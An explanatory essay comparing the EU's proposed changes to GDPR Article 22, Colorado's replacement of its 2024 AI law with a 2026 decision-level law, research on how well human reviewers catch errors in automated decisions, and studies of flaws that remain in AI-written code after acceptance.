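On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data rules. This proposal is separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission wanted to clarify that solely automated decisions are allowed when specific conditions are met, and to relax the contract exception so that a company could automate a decision even if a human could have made it. Recital 38 explains these changes, and the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces it with proposed edits.

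In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy officer at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that under the Commission's wording a company could justify automation simply because its business model depends on it. Her objection to the contract exception seems stronger than the complaint that the proposal turns a prohibition into a permission, because the existing prohibition already has exceptions. A bank can almost always ask an officer to decide on a loan, so a strict reading of "necessary" leaves little room for full automation. Under the Commission's wording, more applicants would probably be refused automatically and have to ask for human intervention afterwards.

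The Council, which represents the member states, soon moved away from this plan. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found in March that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone from the Council's first compromise text. A revised text from the Cypriot presidency is close to the present rule. It restates people's right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

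Two parliamentary committees published a joint draft report in June. It largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from the civil liberties committee's earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after failing to adopt an earlier version (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The summary of the position's GDPR changes in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) mentions no change to Article 22. This is consistent with the earlier drafts, although a short summary could omit a minor rewording.

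Negotiations can begin only once Parliament adopts its own position. It had not yet done so when the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) appeared on 24 November. The proposal is therefore not yet law in December 2026, and the existing Article 22 still applies.

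## Colorado's change from duties on systems to duties on decisions

The EU is still negotiating over Article 22, but Colorado has already replaced its whole AI law. The original statute, passed in 2024, would have required companies to look for discrimination across an entire AI system. Two years later, before it had applied to anyone, the legislature replaced it with one that focuses on explaining individual decisions and letting people ask for a review. Both statutes cover much the same decisions, so comparing them helps show what a system-level duty adds.

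### Two laws in two years

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It was originally due to take effect on 1 February 2026 (Plural Policy, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), but lawmakers later postponed it to 30 June (update to Werner, *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*, 2024). On 14 May 2026, Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed the earlier provisions and replaced them with new requirements (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, 2026). The 2024 law therefore never took effect, and its replacement applies to consequential decisions from 1 January 2027.

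The date when the state can start to enforce the 2026 law is less clear. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued over the 2024 law in April, and the case has carried over to the new one. The Department of Law adopted detailed rules in the second half of November. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the attorney general still has to give a formal opinion on the rules, and that they become final 20 days after publication. xAI has 28 days from their adoption to ask the court to block the law, so its deadline is probably in mid-December. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, but companies' duties still begin on 1 January.

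### What each law requires

Both laws place duties on the deployer and the developer, which is roughly what the AI Act calls the provider. The 2024 law required both to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment by an AI system on grounds such as sex or race. A developer that met certain requirements, such as giving deployers information about the system, was presumed to have taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise.

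Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the main duties that the legislature dropped. But the 2024 law also contained rights for individuals. Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill* describes rights to notice, an explanation, correction of wrong data and an appeal. The legislature thus removed most of the system-level duties and kept a version of the decision-level ones:

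| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Deployer's risk-management programme | Yes | No |
| Deployer's impact assessment | Every year | No |
| Report to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
| Developer's information for deployers | Yes | Yes, with notice of important updates |
| Notice to the person before use | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes | Within 30 days |
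| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes, on request |
| Second look at the decision | Appeal | Human review, if commercially reasonable |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also requires developers and deployers to keep records of their compliance for at least three years. A developer's records must include version numbers and logs of changes to the software, while a deployer "may" keep the same items.

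Under the law, "meaningful human review" requires a reviewer who has training and the authority to override the decision, considers the available relevant primary evidence, and does not default to the tool's output. The reviewer must also know the tool's purpose, its important limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind the output. The deployer does not have to show the reviewer proprietary source code, so a reviewer can find that a result is wrong without being able to see which line of code caused the error.

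### When the duties apply

The 2026 law applies to a tool only if it "materially influences" a consequential decision. This means the tool's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. The law normally covers a tool that ranks job applicants, even if a manager makes the final choice, but it does not cover software that only sorts applications into folders.

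The GDPR's Article 22 stops applying once a person takes a real part in the decision, but Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that Colorado has no such exemption for companies whose staff review every output. It can be hard to know, though, whether a score swayed a manager who also read the application. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes how the October draft of the rules handled this. If the manager saw the score and the decision matched it, the score was presumed to be a material influence unless the employer proved otherwise. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) says that, under the adopted rules, an output may also count if the employer uses it to narrow what the manager considers.

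California's rules also apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027, but they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A hiring tool is therefore not covered if a competent recruiter analyses its output and can depart from it. Where the rules do apply, people get notice, an explanation on request and, with some exceptions, a right to opt out of the automated decision, according to Taft's *Reminder* (2026). Colorado's law does not include that right to opt out.

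Colorado requires a company to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Colorado General Assembly did not define this phrase, but it does not limit the duties to give notice, explain a decision or tell people how to correct their data. Suppose a retailer rejects 10,000 applicants a year and 5% ask for a review that takes half an hour. The reviews would take 250 hours, or about six weeks for one employee, which a large retailer could hardly call unreasonable. A ten-person firm with a very popular vacancy might have a better argument that offering reviews is not commercially reasonable.

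PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the adopted rules specify when a company may decline a request. Mondaq's *The Statute Was The Threat. The Rule Is The Invoice* (2026), a commentary on the August draft, points out that small businesses have no exemption, so they depend on how the attorney general interprets the phrase.

### One coding error in a hiring tool

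Suppose a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants partly by years of experience, and a Denver hotel chain uses it to choose whom to interview. A coding agent rewrites the code that adds up the years. The new version stores only one job per employer, so a second job with the same employer overwrites the first. The tests use CVs that list each employer only once, and an engineer approves the change.

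One applicant worked at a hotel for eight years, spent two years looking after her child and then went back for a year. The tool now credits her with one year of experience instead of nine. The chain requires at least five years, so it rejects her.

Under the 2024 law, the developer's duty of reasonable care could have led it to find the error before release. More women than men leave work to look after children, so a careful developer might have tested the tool on people who had returned to a former employer. The hotel chain's risk-management programme could also have required a check of each new version. Otherwise, the next opportunity to find the error would have been the chain's annual impact assessment, eleven months away if the last one was in January and the error arrived in February.

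Even then, the assessment could easily have missed the error. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and the correct tool would shortlist 250 of each. Because of the error, 15 of those women and 5 of those men miss out on interviews, so the tool shortlists 23.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of at least one percentage point more often than not. Running the old and new versions on the same CVs would identify all 20 people affected, but a company looking for discrimination might only compare the overall rates. If ten women and ten men had missed out instead, those rates would have been equal.

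If the assessment uncovered discrimination, the chain would have had to report it to the attorney general within 90 days, but the report would probably have come many months after the first wrong rejection.

Under the 2026 law, the applicant herself would most likely discover the error. The chain has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in it, and must tell her how to request more information. The statute entitles her to the types and sources of the data, such as "employment history, from your CV", which is accurate but doesn't reveal the mistake. The October draft required the employer to disclose more, including any score or inference it had used and the data behind it. If her letter lists "one year of experience", she will see the mistake immediately.

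She can then ask for a human review. The reviewer has to look at the primary evidence, her CV, and can count nine years in a few seconds. Review and override work as well here as they did for the paid-off car loan. The right to correct data helps her less, because her CV was accurate and the law does not require companies to correct scores. She could argue that "one year" is inaccurate personal data, but correcting it would still help only her.

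Speed matters too, because the chain may already have given the job to somebody else. The October draft would have required employers to pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected the data.

The chain has found a fault in one decision, but the law doesn't require it to tell the software firm or look for the other 19 people. As in the salary example under the GDPR, reviewing single cases can easily leave a shared error in place. Version numbers and change logs would help if somebody did investigate.

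The developer's duty to announce updates is more useful after the discovery than before it. The duty covers any update that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect the tool's outputs. As with substantial modifications under the AI Act, a firm that sees the change as tidying would probably announce nothing, although the attorney general could argue that it should have compared the two versions. The law exempts bug fixes that do not materially influence outputs, but the repair changes who gets an interview, so the firm would probably have to notify every employer that uses the tool. A careful employer could then review its past rejections, though the law does not require it to.

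### The same developer's research code

Suppose the software firm's researchers ask the coding agent for a script to compare two ways of training a new ranking model on old CVs. An engineer approves the script, which contains a mistake that makes the worse method look better. Nobody has applied for a job, and the script's result is a judgment about training methods.

The 2026 law defines automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal data and produces output for a decision about an individual. The old CVs may contain personal data, but the script's output does not help anyone decide about a particular person. The law also exempts companies that develop and use such technology solely for research, if they do not use it in a consequential decision, and companies that develop and use it solely for internal purposes, if they do not offer it to others for such decisions.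 The 2024 law would not have applied to the script either, because it covered AI that was a substantial factor in deciding who got a job, a loan or another listed service.

If the firm adopts the worse method and sells the resulting model as a hiring tool, the tool influences consequential decisions, and the 2026 law then requires the firm to tell employers about the tool's known limitations. But the firm does not know that the method is worse. The 2024 law would have added the duty of care and the annual assessment, which might have uncovered the problem if it disadvantaged one group more than another. If the tool became worse at recognising good applicants of every kind, an assessment for discrimination would have been unlikely to flag it.

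The data filter that removed Hindi pages is even further from the decisions the 2026 law covers. The law excludes technology that answers questions in ordinary language if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its use policy forbids using it for them. A developer can therefore keep a general-purpose chatbot, and all the research behind it, outside the law. Some other states directly regulate the companies that build the most advanced models, but National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) notes that those laws focus on systemic or catastrophic risks. A model's poor Hindi is unlikely to count as such a risk.

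### Whether the narrower law is an improvement

Supporters of the 2026 law can reasonably say that it costs less and is easier to follow. Under the 2024 law, if 300 employers used the same hiring tool, many of them would have had to assess it separately every year. A company can also check whether it sent a letter within 30 days much more easily than whether it took "reasonable care".

These advantages are smaller than they look because this law is disputed too. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants at the October hearing disagreed about the term "materially influence" and about meaningful human review. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the final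 rules are published. He also complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of the rules' cost.

Another argument for the 2026 law is that it gives people rights they can use. The rejected applicant gets much more from a human review than from an impact assessment in a company's files. But the 2024 law would also have given her an appeal, so this argument supports keeping the individual rights, not abolishing the assessments. The new definition of meaningful review is an improvement if people know what to ask a reviewer to check. Thornhill, a graduate student who filed a comment on the rules, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026) that people need to be able to identify the grounds of a decision before they can challenge it.

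The stronger objection is that the 2026 law leaves most of the work of detecting discrimination to the people a tool has rejected. The 2024 law would have made companies look for discrimination before anyone complained, and given a legal defence to those that followed a recognised risk framework and found and fixed their own violations. Jones Walker still recommend keeping such testing programmes, but note that the law no longer rewards them. Companies still have some incentive to test, because the 2026 law leaves them open to discrimination suits and divides fault between developer and deployer.

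Enforcement may also be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for this in the 2026–27 fiscal year, although the law applies for only half of that year. Consumer Reports expected the attorney general to enforce the 2024 law too, which had more duties and would have needed more staff.

No company ever had to comply with the 2024 law, so nobody can know how well it would have worked. Its assessments could have missed the error in the hiring example, so restoring them would not be enough. A duty to tell the developer about confirmed errors, like the one the AI Act places on deployers, would cost far less and would help with errors unrelated to discrimination, though a reviewer would still have to notice the first error.

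## How well people catch errors in decisions about people

Experiments suggest that reviewers who have the right evidence notice wrong decisions less reliably than the examples so far have mostly assumed. If people also review loan and job applications badly, an engineer who misses a flaw in code may only show that human review is weak everywhere.

### What Green found in 41 policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings. He considered only oversight at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, which is what a decision-level duty requires. Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials can depart from an algorithm's advice, and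 seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green first finds that little evidence supports these policies. Psychologists have documented automation bias for decades, and it leads to two kinds of error. A credit officer makes an error of commission if she upholds the system's refusal even though the bank statements in front of her contradict it. If she never opens a file because the system raised no alert, she makes an error of omission. In one study Green cites, London police officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

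People also override algorithms when they shouldn't. American judges frequently detain defendants whom a risk assessment recommended for release, and several studies found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

People do sometimes catch errors. Staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. It may have helped that they knew what the caller had told them as well as the tool's score. Green mentions this result but thinks most research points the other way. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls the results mixed.

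Green's second finding is that oversight policies make flawed algorithms look safe and shift the blame for failures to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green bases this finding on cases like Detroit and does not measure how often this happens. The finding also depends on the first one, because a reviewer who reliably caught errors would actually make an algorithm safer.

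### Two experiments on hiring and lending

Much of the research Green reviewed is about risk scores and older automated systems. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a more recent experiment, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality, and a "fair" AI, which did not. The generic AI strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

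Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one applicant from each pair. Some decided without an AI, and others saw grades from one of the two AIs. They earned more if the applicant they chose did well. The researchers told the people who used the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and they didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when tossing a coin would have given 50%. The longer account by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, compares their results with what the AI's recommendations would have achieved. The lending figures are points repaid on a loan of 100, and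 the hiring figures are sums solved:

| Task and AI | No AI | With AI advice | Following every recommendation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lending, generic AI | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair AI | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The last column probably overstates how well the AIs perform, because it shows their results on the same applicants they had learned from. Still, the professionals did no better with advice than without it, and no better than chance.

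The generic AI had little influence, but it still affected who was chosen. Fewer Italians were chosen when professionals used it. Its effect on women is less clear. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. The conference paper reports that the generic AI turned this into discrimination against women, while in the longer report's main analysis it reduced discrimination against men and made male professionals biased against women.

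*No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, found much stronger reliance on AI. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 528 participants selected candidates for 16 jobs from equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. They chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that when a simulated language model was severely biased, participants picked its preferred candidates about 90% of the time.

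The 55% and the 90% are not directly comparable. Wilson's candidates were equally qualified, so participants may have followed the recommendation when the CVs gave them no reason to prefer one candidate. Gaudeul's professionals saw applicants who differed in age, education, income and interview score, and many had firm views about which of these mattered. This may explain the difference between the figures, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

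In both experiments, human review did not remove the AI's bias. But Wilson's participants relied on bad advice, while Gaudeul's professionals often ignored advice that would have earned them more. A warning against over-reliance might help Wilson's participants but make the professionals' choices worse.

Experience may not solve this problem either. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters at the job site Jobindex, cites earlier research in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when both had a better one. The usual explanation is that people stop paying attention when the AI is good.

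### When overrides add errors

A reviewer can catch most of an AI's errors and still make the results worse. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 wrong. An officer corrects 30 of those 50 but also wrongly overrides 4% of the 950 correct decisions, which is 38. The bank ends up with 58 wrong decisions instead of 50.

If the AI had got 200 decisions wrong, the same officer, at the same rates, would have corrected 120 of them and made 32 correct decisions wrong, reducing the total errors to 112. As AI systems improve, reviewers therefore have to be more careful about overriding them just to avoid adding more errors than they fix.

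This calculation is less of a problem when applicants request the review, because a larger share of the reviewed decisions will probably be wrong and the applicant may bring evidence that the AI didn't have. The case for the GDPR's right to human intervention is therefore stronger than the case for requiring an officer to approve every decision, although the right leads to reviews for far fewer people.

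### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight, which they define mainly as reducing risk. The overseer needs:

- causal power, meaning that they can actually change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what to do about it;
- self-control, meaning that they can decide on an action and carry it out, which also requires them to stay attentive;
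- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

A credit officer who can reverse a refusal has causal power. If she has only 72 seconds for each file, she may lack epistemic access, because she doesn't have time to read the bank statements. By the two-hundredth file, she may also be too tired to concentrate.

Laws can require that overseers have authority and training, but they can't easily ensure that overseers have the right intentions. In follow-up interviews, Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. In the experiment, some had also overridden the fair AI to favour the kind of applicant they preferred, and better information about the AI would not have stopped them.

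### Missed errors and invisible errors

Reviewers can fail to catch an error in two ways. They miss it if they have the evidence to see it but don't, as when an officer overlooks the final car payment in a bank statement. The error is invisible if nothing they have would reveal it. For example, an officer whose file shows only the final score can't see that it includes an excessive deduction for a house move.

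Whether a reviewer missed an error or could not have found it depends on what the reviewer gets to see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a hiring system that transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Suppose an applicant says she has managed forty people and the system writes "fourteen". A recruiter who sees only the score cannot find the error. If the recruiter also has the video but doesn't watch it, she has missed an error she could have found.

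Reviewers catch a share of all errors equal to *v* × *d*, where *v* is the share of errors visible to them and *d* is the share of visible errors they notice. If 60 of 100 wrong refusals are visible and reviewers notice half of those, they catch 30. Better training might raise *d* to 80%, and they would then catch 48, but even reviewers who noticed every visible error would catch only 60. Giving reviewers the interview videos might make another 20 errors visible, and they would then catch 40 even if they still noticed only half.

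More time, training and better software can all raise *d*, but the evidence for them is uneven. Green notes that people can work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it. Explanations sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Sterz and colleagues describe having the AI offer a short list that very probably contains the right answer, from which a person chooses. This has made decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

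Some errors can be caught only with different information or a later check. Bias often cannot be seen in a single decision. If two candidates are equally qualified, choosing the white one is not obviously a mistake, and the pattern appears only when somebody counts the choices across many vacancies. Other errors take time to appear, because a recruiter cannot yet know how well an applicant will do the job, and the company will never find out how the people it rejects would have done. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regularly monitoring the decisions that people and AI make together, partly because the professionals complained that they never learned whether they had chosen well.

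This distinction also affects what their experiment can show. An applicant's age and income are poor predictors of how fast they can add, so the professionals' poor results don't mean that they would overlook a paid-off car loan. Their response to the generic AI's bias is stronger evidence that people let visible problems through. The AI's grades for gender and nationality were on the screen, next to a better overall grade for the man or the German, and the professionals still followed it as often as they followed the fair AI.

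### Awareness as a legal duty

The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this duty does not require anyone to reduce the bias. The duty falls on the provider, although the deployer controls some causes of the bias, such as how an employer organises the work. The deployer's separate duty to assign competent, trained overseers partly fills this gap.

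A warning may not change much. Professionals in Gaudeul's study were warned about the AI's bias, but this did not make them warier of the generic AI than of the fair one. The evidence is only indirect, because the warning did not address their own tendency to rely on the AI.

Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because to prove over-reliance an authority needs to know what the right decision would have been. This is easy to establish for a car loan with a final payment on record, but may be impossible for a judgment about who would make the best hotel manager.

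### Testing whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether a company meets the AI Act's oversight requirements. An auditor could use a checklist to check, for example, whether the overseer has learned about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but a bank could pass with an officer who approves every output. The alternative is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a while and researchers count how many wrong outputs the overseers catch.

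Such experiments need to be fairly large. Suppose a bank secretly adds 20 files with known errors to an officer's normal work, and she catches 14, or 70%. With so few files, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. If she caught 140 of 200, the range would narrow to about 63% to 76%. The bank may also have to repeat the test when it updates the system or hires new officers. Langer and colleagues worry about the cost for small companies, but they warn that without concrete standards, almost any oversight could count as compliant.

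A bank could also include invisible errors in the test. If no officer caught the wrong deduction for a house move, the bank would learn that its officers need more information. But someone at the bank would first have to think of that error.

Green wants government agencies to do this kind of testing before they adopt an algorithm. Under his proposal for "institutional oversight", an agency would first have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and show evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the plan. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

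This would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to rely on human oversight, which seems right given how poorly reviewers did in these experiments. But the proposal is slower and more expensive than requiring a person to make the final decision, and private companies have no obvious equivalent of public approval. It also works best for repetitive tasks. A credit officer reviews thousands of similar files, so her results this month are a reasonable guide to the next. Code changes vary much more, so an engineer who catches most errors in one set may do far worse on another.

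## Flaws that stay in AI-written code after it is accepted

Review is easier to study for code than for loan and job applications, because a public software project keeps every version of its code. Researchers can go back to an old change, see what was wrong with it and check whether anyone has fixed it since. Several teams have recently done this for AI-written code.

### What 300,000 AI commits left behind

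*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 commits, or saved sets of changes, from 6,299 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each commit carried a name, e-mail address or note that identified one of five AI coding assistants as its author or co-author.

The researchers used static analysis, in which software checks code for known types of mistakes without running it. They analysed each affected file before and after the commit. If a warning appeared only in the later version, on a line the commit had changed, they counted it as an issue introduced by that commit. They also matched old warnings that had moved to new line numbers. Inserting ten lines at the top of a file pushes every old warning down by ten lines, and without this matching, all of them would have been attributed to the AI.

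Of the 484,366 introduced issues, 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to understand or maintain but don't necessarily break it. Correctness issues, which can make a program fail, made up 6.0%, and security issues made up 4.7%. The issues were concentrated in 9.1% of the commits. Only about one commit in 180 introduced a correctness issue, and about one in 60 a security issue.

Liu and colleagues then looked for each issue in the latest version of its project. They could track 464,900 issues, and 22.7% of them were still there:

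| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 51,672 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 31,492 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 17,307 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 4,893 | 22.8% |

The oldest group doesn't have the smallest share of issues left, although it should if developers steadily worked through old problems. Perhaps developers either remove an issue fairly soon or leave it alone. But the groups come from different periods and partly from different projects, so the table isn't enough to confirm this.

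### A constant that nobody defined

One of the paper's examples comes from librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras. GitHub Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`, as programmers often do to explain what a number is for. But it never defined the constant, so the script crashed when it reached that line. The error stayed in the code for over three weeks, until a maintainer added the missing definition.

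A reviewer could easily overlook this mistake, because the new line looks tidier than the old one and the problem is a missing line. But the reviewer had everything needed to find it, like a credit officer who overlooks the final car payment in a bank statement. A static analysis tool would have flagged the mistake in seconds.

The same is true of nearly everything Liu and colleagues counted, since their method finds only problems that software can detect by reading the code. The data filter that discarded Hindi pages would probably have produced no warning, so their figures reveal little about flaws of that kind. The figures do show that many detectable flaws get into shared code, and that a developer could stop some of them with less effort by running an automatic check than by having a second person read the code.

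### Why 22.7% is not the failure rate of human review

Most of the surviving issues are minor. An unused variable, for example, may stay in a program for years without affecting anyone. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed.

Some code smells are more serious than the name suggests. In ArchiveBox, a program that saves copies of web pages, Claude Code wrote a passage that silently ignored any error while loading a file, so if the file was damaged, the program would carry on without the data. In this case, a developer corrected the passage within hours in response to comments from an AI review tool.

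The measurements also contain errors. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that 14 were false alarms. In a similar number of cases, the software was wrong about whether the issue was still present. An issue also counts as resolved if someone deletes the whole file, so the true survival rate may be slightly higher.

More seriously, the researchers did not establish whether a person had reviewed each commit. They think it unlikely that people thoroughly review all AI-written code, given how quickly the assistants produce it. They also searched every branch of each project, so some commits may never have reached the main code. The survival rate therefore includes both issues that a reviewer missed and issues that nobody looked for.

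Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, avoid part of this difficulty by studying only merged pull requests. They compared the code before and after the merge of 1,210 pull requests in which AI agents had tried to fix a bug in a Python project. The analysis software found new issues in 190 of the pull requests (16%). Most of these issues were again code smells. Only 48 were bugs, but the software rated 41 of those "blocker", its highest severity.

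All 1,210 pull requests had been accepted, so acceptance did not guarantee sound code. But the paper notes that projects increasingly merge such pull requests with little or no human intervention, so acceptance doesn't show that a person reviewed the code. A tool's severity rating also doesn't show that a bug harmed any user. Even if every bug was in a different pull request, 96% of the pull requests introduced none that the tool could detect.

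### How a flaw can be invisible in the code under review

A reviewer normally sees a diff, which shows the lines a change adds and removes. Whether those lines are correct often depends on something outside the diff.

Flaws in AI-written code may depend on other components. The most common bug that Cynthia and colleagues found was a call to a function with the wrong number of arguments, the values that the function needs to do its job. Suppose an agent writes a line that calls an invoice function with a customer, an amount and a date. If that function, defined in another file, accepts only a customer and an amount, the program will crash. The line itself looks fine, so the reviewer has to open the other file to see the problem.

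Some flaws in AI-written code become dangerous only if the code later changes. Copilot added a command to a project called hysteria2 with a setting that would let an attacker run their own commands if untrusted text ever became part of it. The command was fixed text, so it was not necessarily dangerous at the time. It could have become dangerous if a later change had inserted user input, and the person reviewing that change might not have checked how the program ran the command. A developer removed the risky setting before Liu and colleagues wrote about it.

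Other flaws show up only with rare inputs or conditions. In December 2024, the AI agent Devin added a web request to a search tool without setting a time limit. The request works when the website responds, but if the website doesn't, the program may wait forever. The line was still in the code when Liu and colleagues checked.

If a flaw appears only under a rare condition, testing will find it only if someone thinks to check that condition or a test happens to trigger it. If a problem occurs in one use out of 10,000, a set of 200 randomly chosen tests has about a 2% chance of hitting it. A service that handles 50,000 uses a day will hit it about five times on the first day.

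The hardest flaws for an engineer to see may be those that break a convention the code doesn't state. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, planted one bug in each of five short functions and had Claude review each function five times. Claude found textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, every time. Zietsman then repeated the test with code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One function estimated an interest rate by drawing a straight line between two known points, but the convention in bond markets is a logarithmic method. Claude missed this in all five reviews, each time raising a concern about the order of the data instead and declaring the function correct. It caught the other four bugs in 19 of 20 reviews.

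A third experiment used four AI reviewers: Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. One function checked the order of diagnoses in medical records. Under the American coding rules, an external cause cannot be the main diagnosis, so if a patient breaks a wrist in a fall, the record must list the broken wrist first. The function got this rule wrong, and all four models missed the error in all five of their reviews. In code for a rule about aircraft fuel reserves, Gemini found the bug every time, while Claude stated in every review that the wrong figures were the official ones.

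These experiments are very small, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test the idea, so the results can't show how common such flaws are. Small hints in the code also affected the results. When Zietsman deleted an unused line from one function, Amazon Q's score fell from five out of five to two. The experiments also included no human reviewers. A specialist in medical records would probably spot the diagnosis error at once, while a good engineer who had never worked in a hospital might do no better than the models.

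Zietsman proposes writing automatic tests for the required behaviour before a person or an AI writes the code. Such tests caught every planted bug, but whoever wrote them knew exactly where the bugs were. An accident in the second experiment is perhaps better evidence that writing down the required behaviour helps. In the first run, the descriptions above the functions stated the conventions, so Claude could compare the code with the descriptions. Zietsman had to remove them to make the experiment meaningful.

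The lender in the earlier credit-scoring example follows such an unstated convention when it leaves the closing date blank and marks closed loans with a code. A law that requires a competent reviewer would help there only if competence included knowing how lenders keep their records as well as how to program.

### Whether agents introduce more bugs than people

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Cynthia and colleagues compared AI-written code with human-written code, so their results don't show that AI-written code is worse. Liu and colleagues decided against the comparison because developers can use AI without leaving a trace, which makes it hard to assemble a sample of purely human work.

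In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people from the same Python projects. They searched for later commits whose messages contained words such as "fix" or "crash", and traced the corrected lines back to the change that had introduced them. A smaller share of the agents' pull requests had introduced a bug in all four periods they examined, but the difference was statistically significant in only one period, and even then it was negligible in size.

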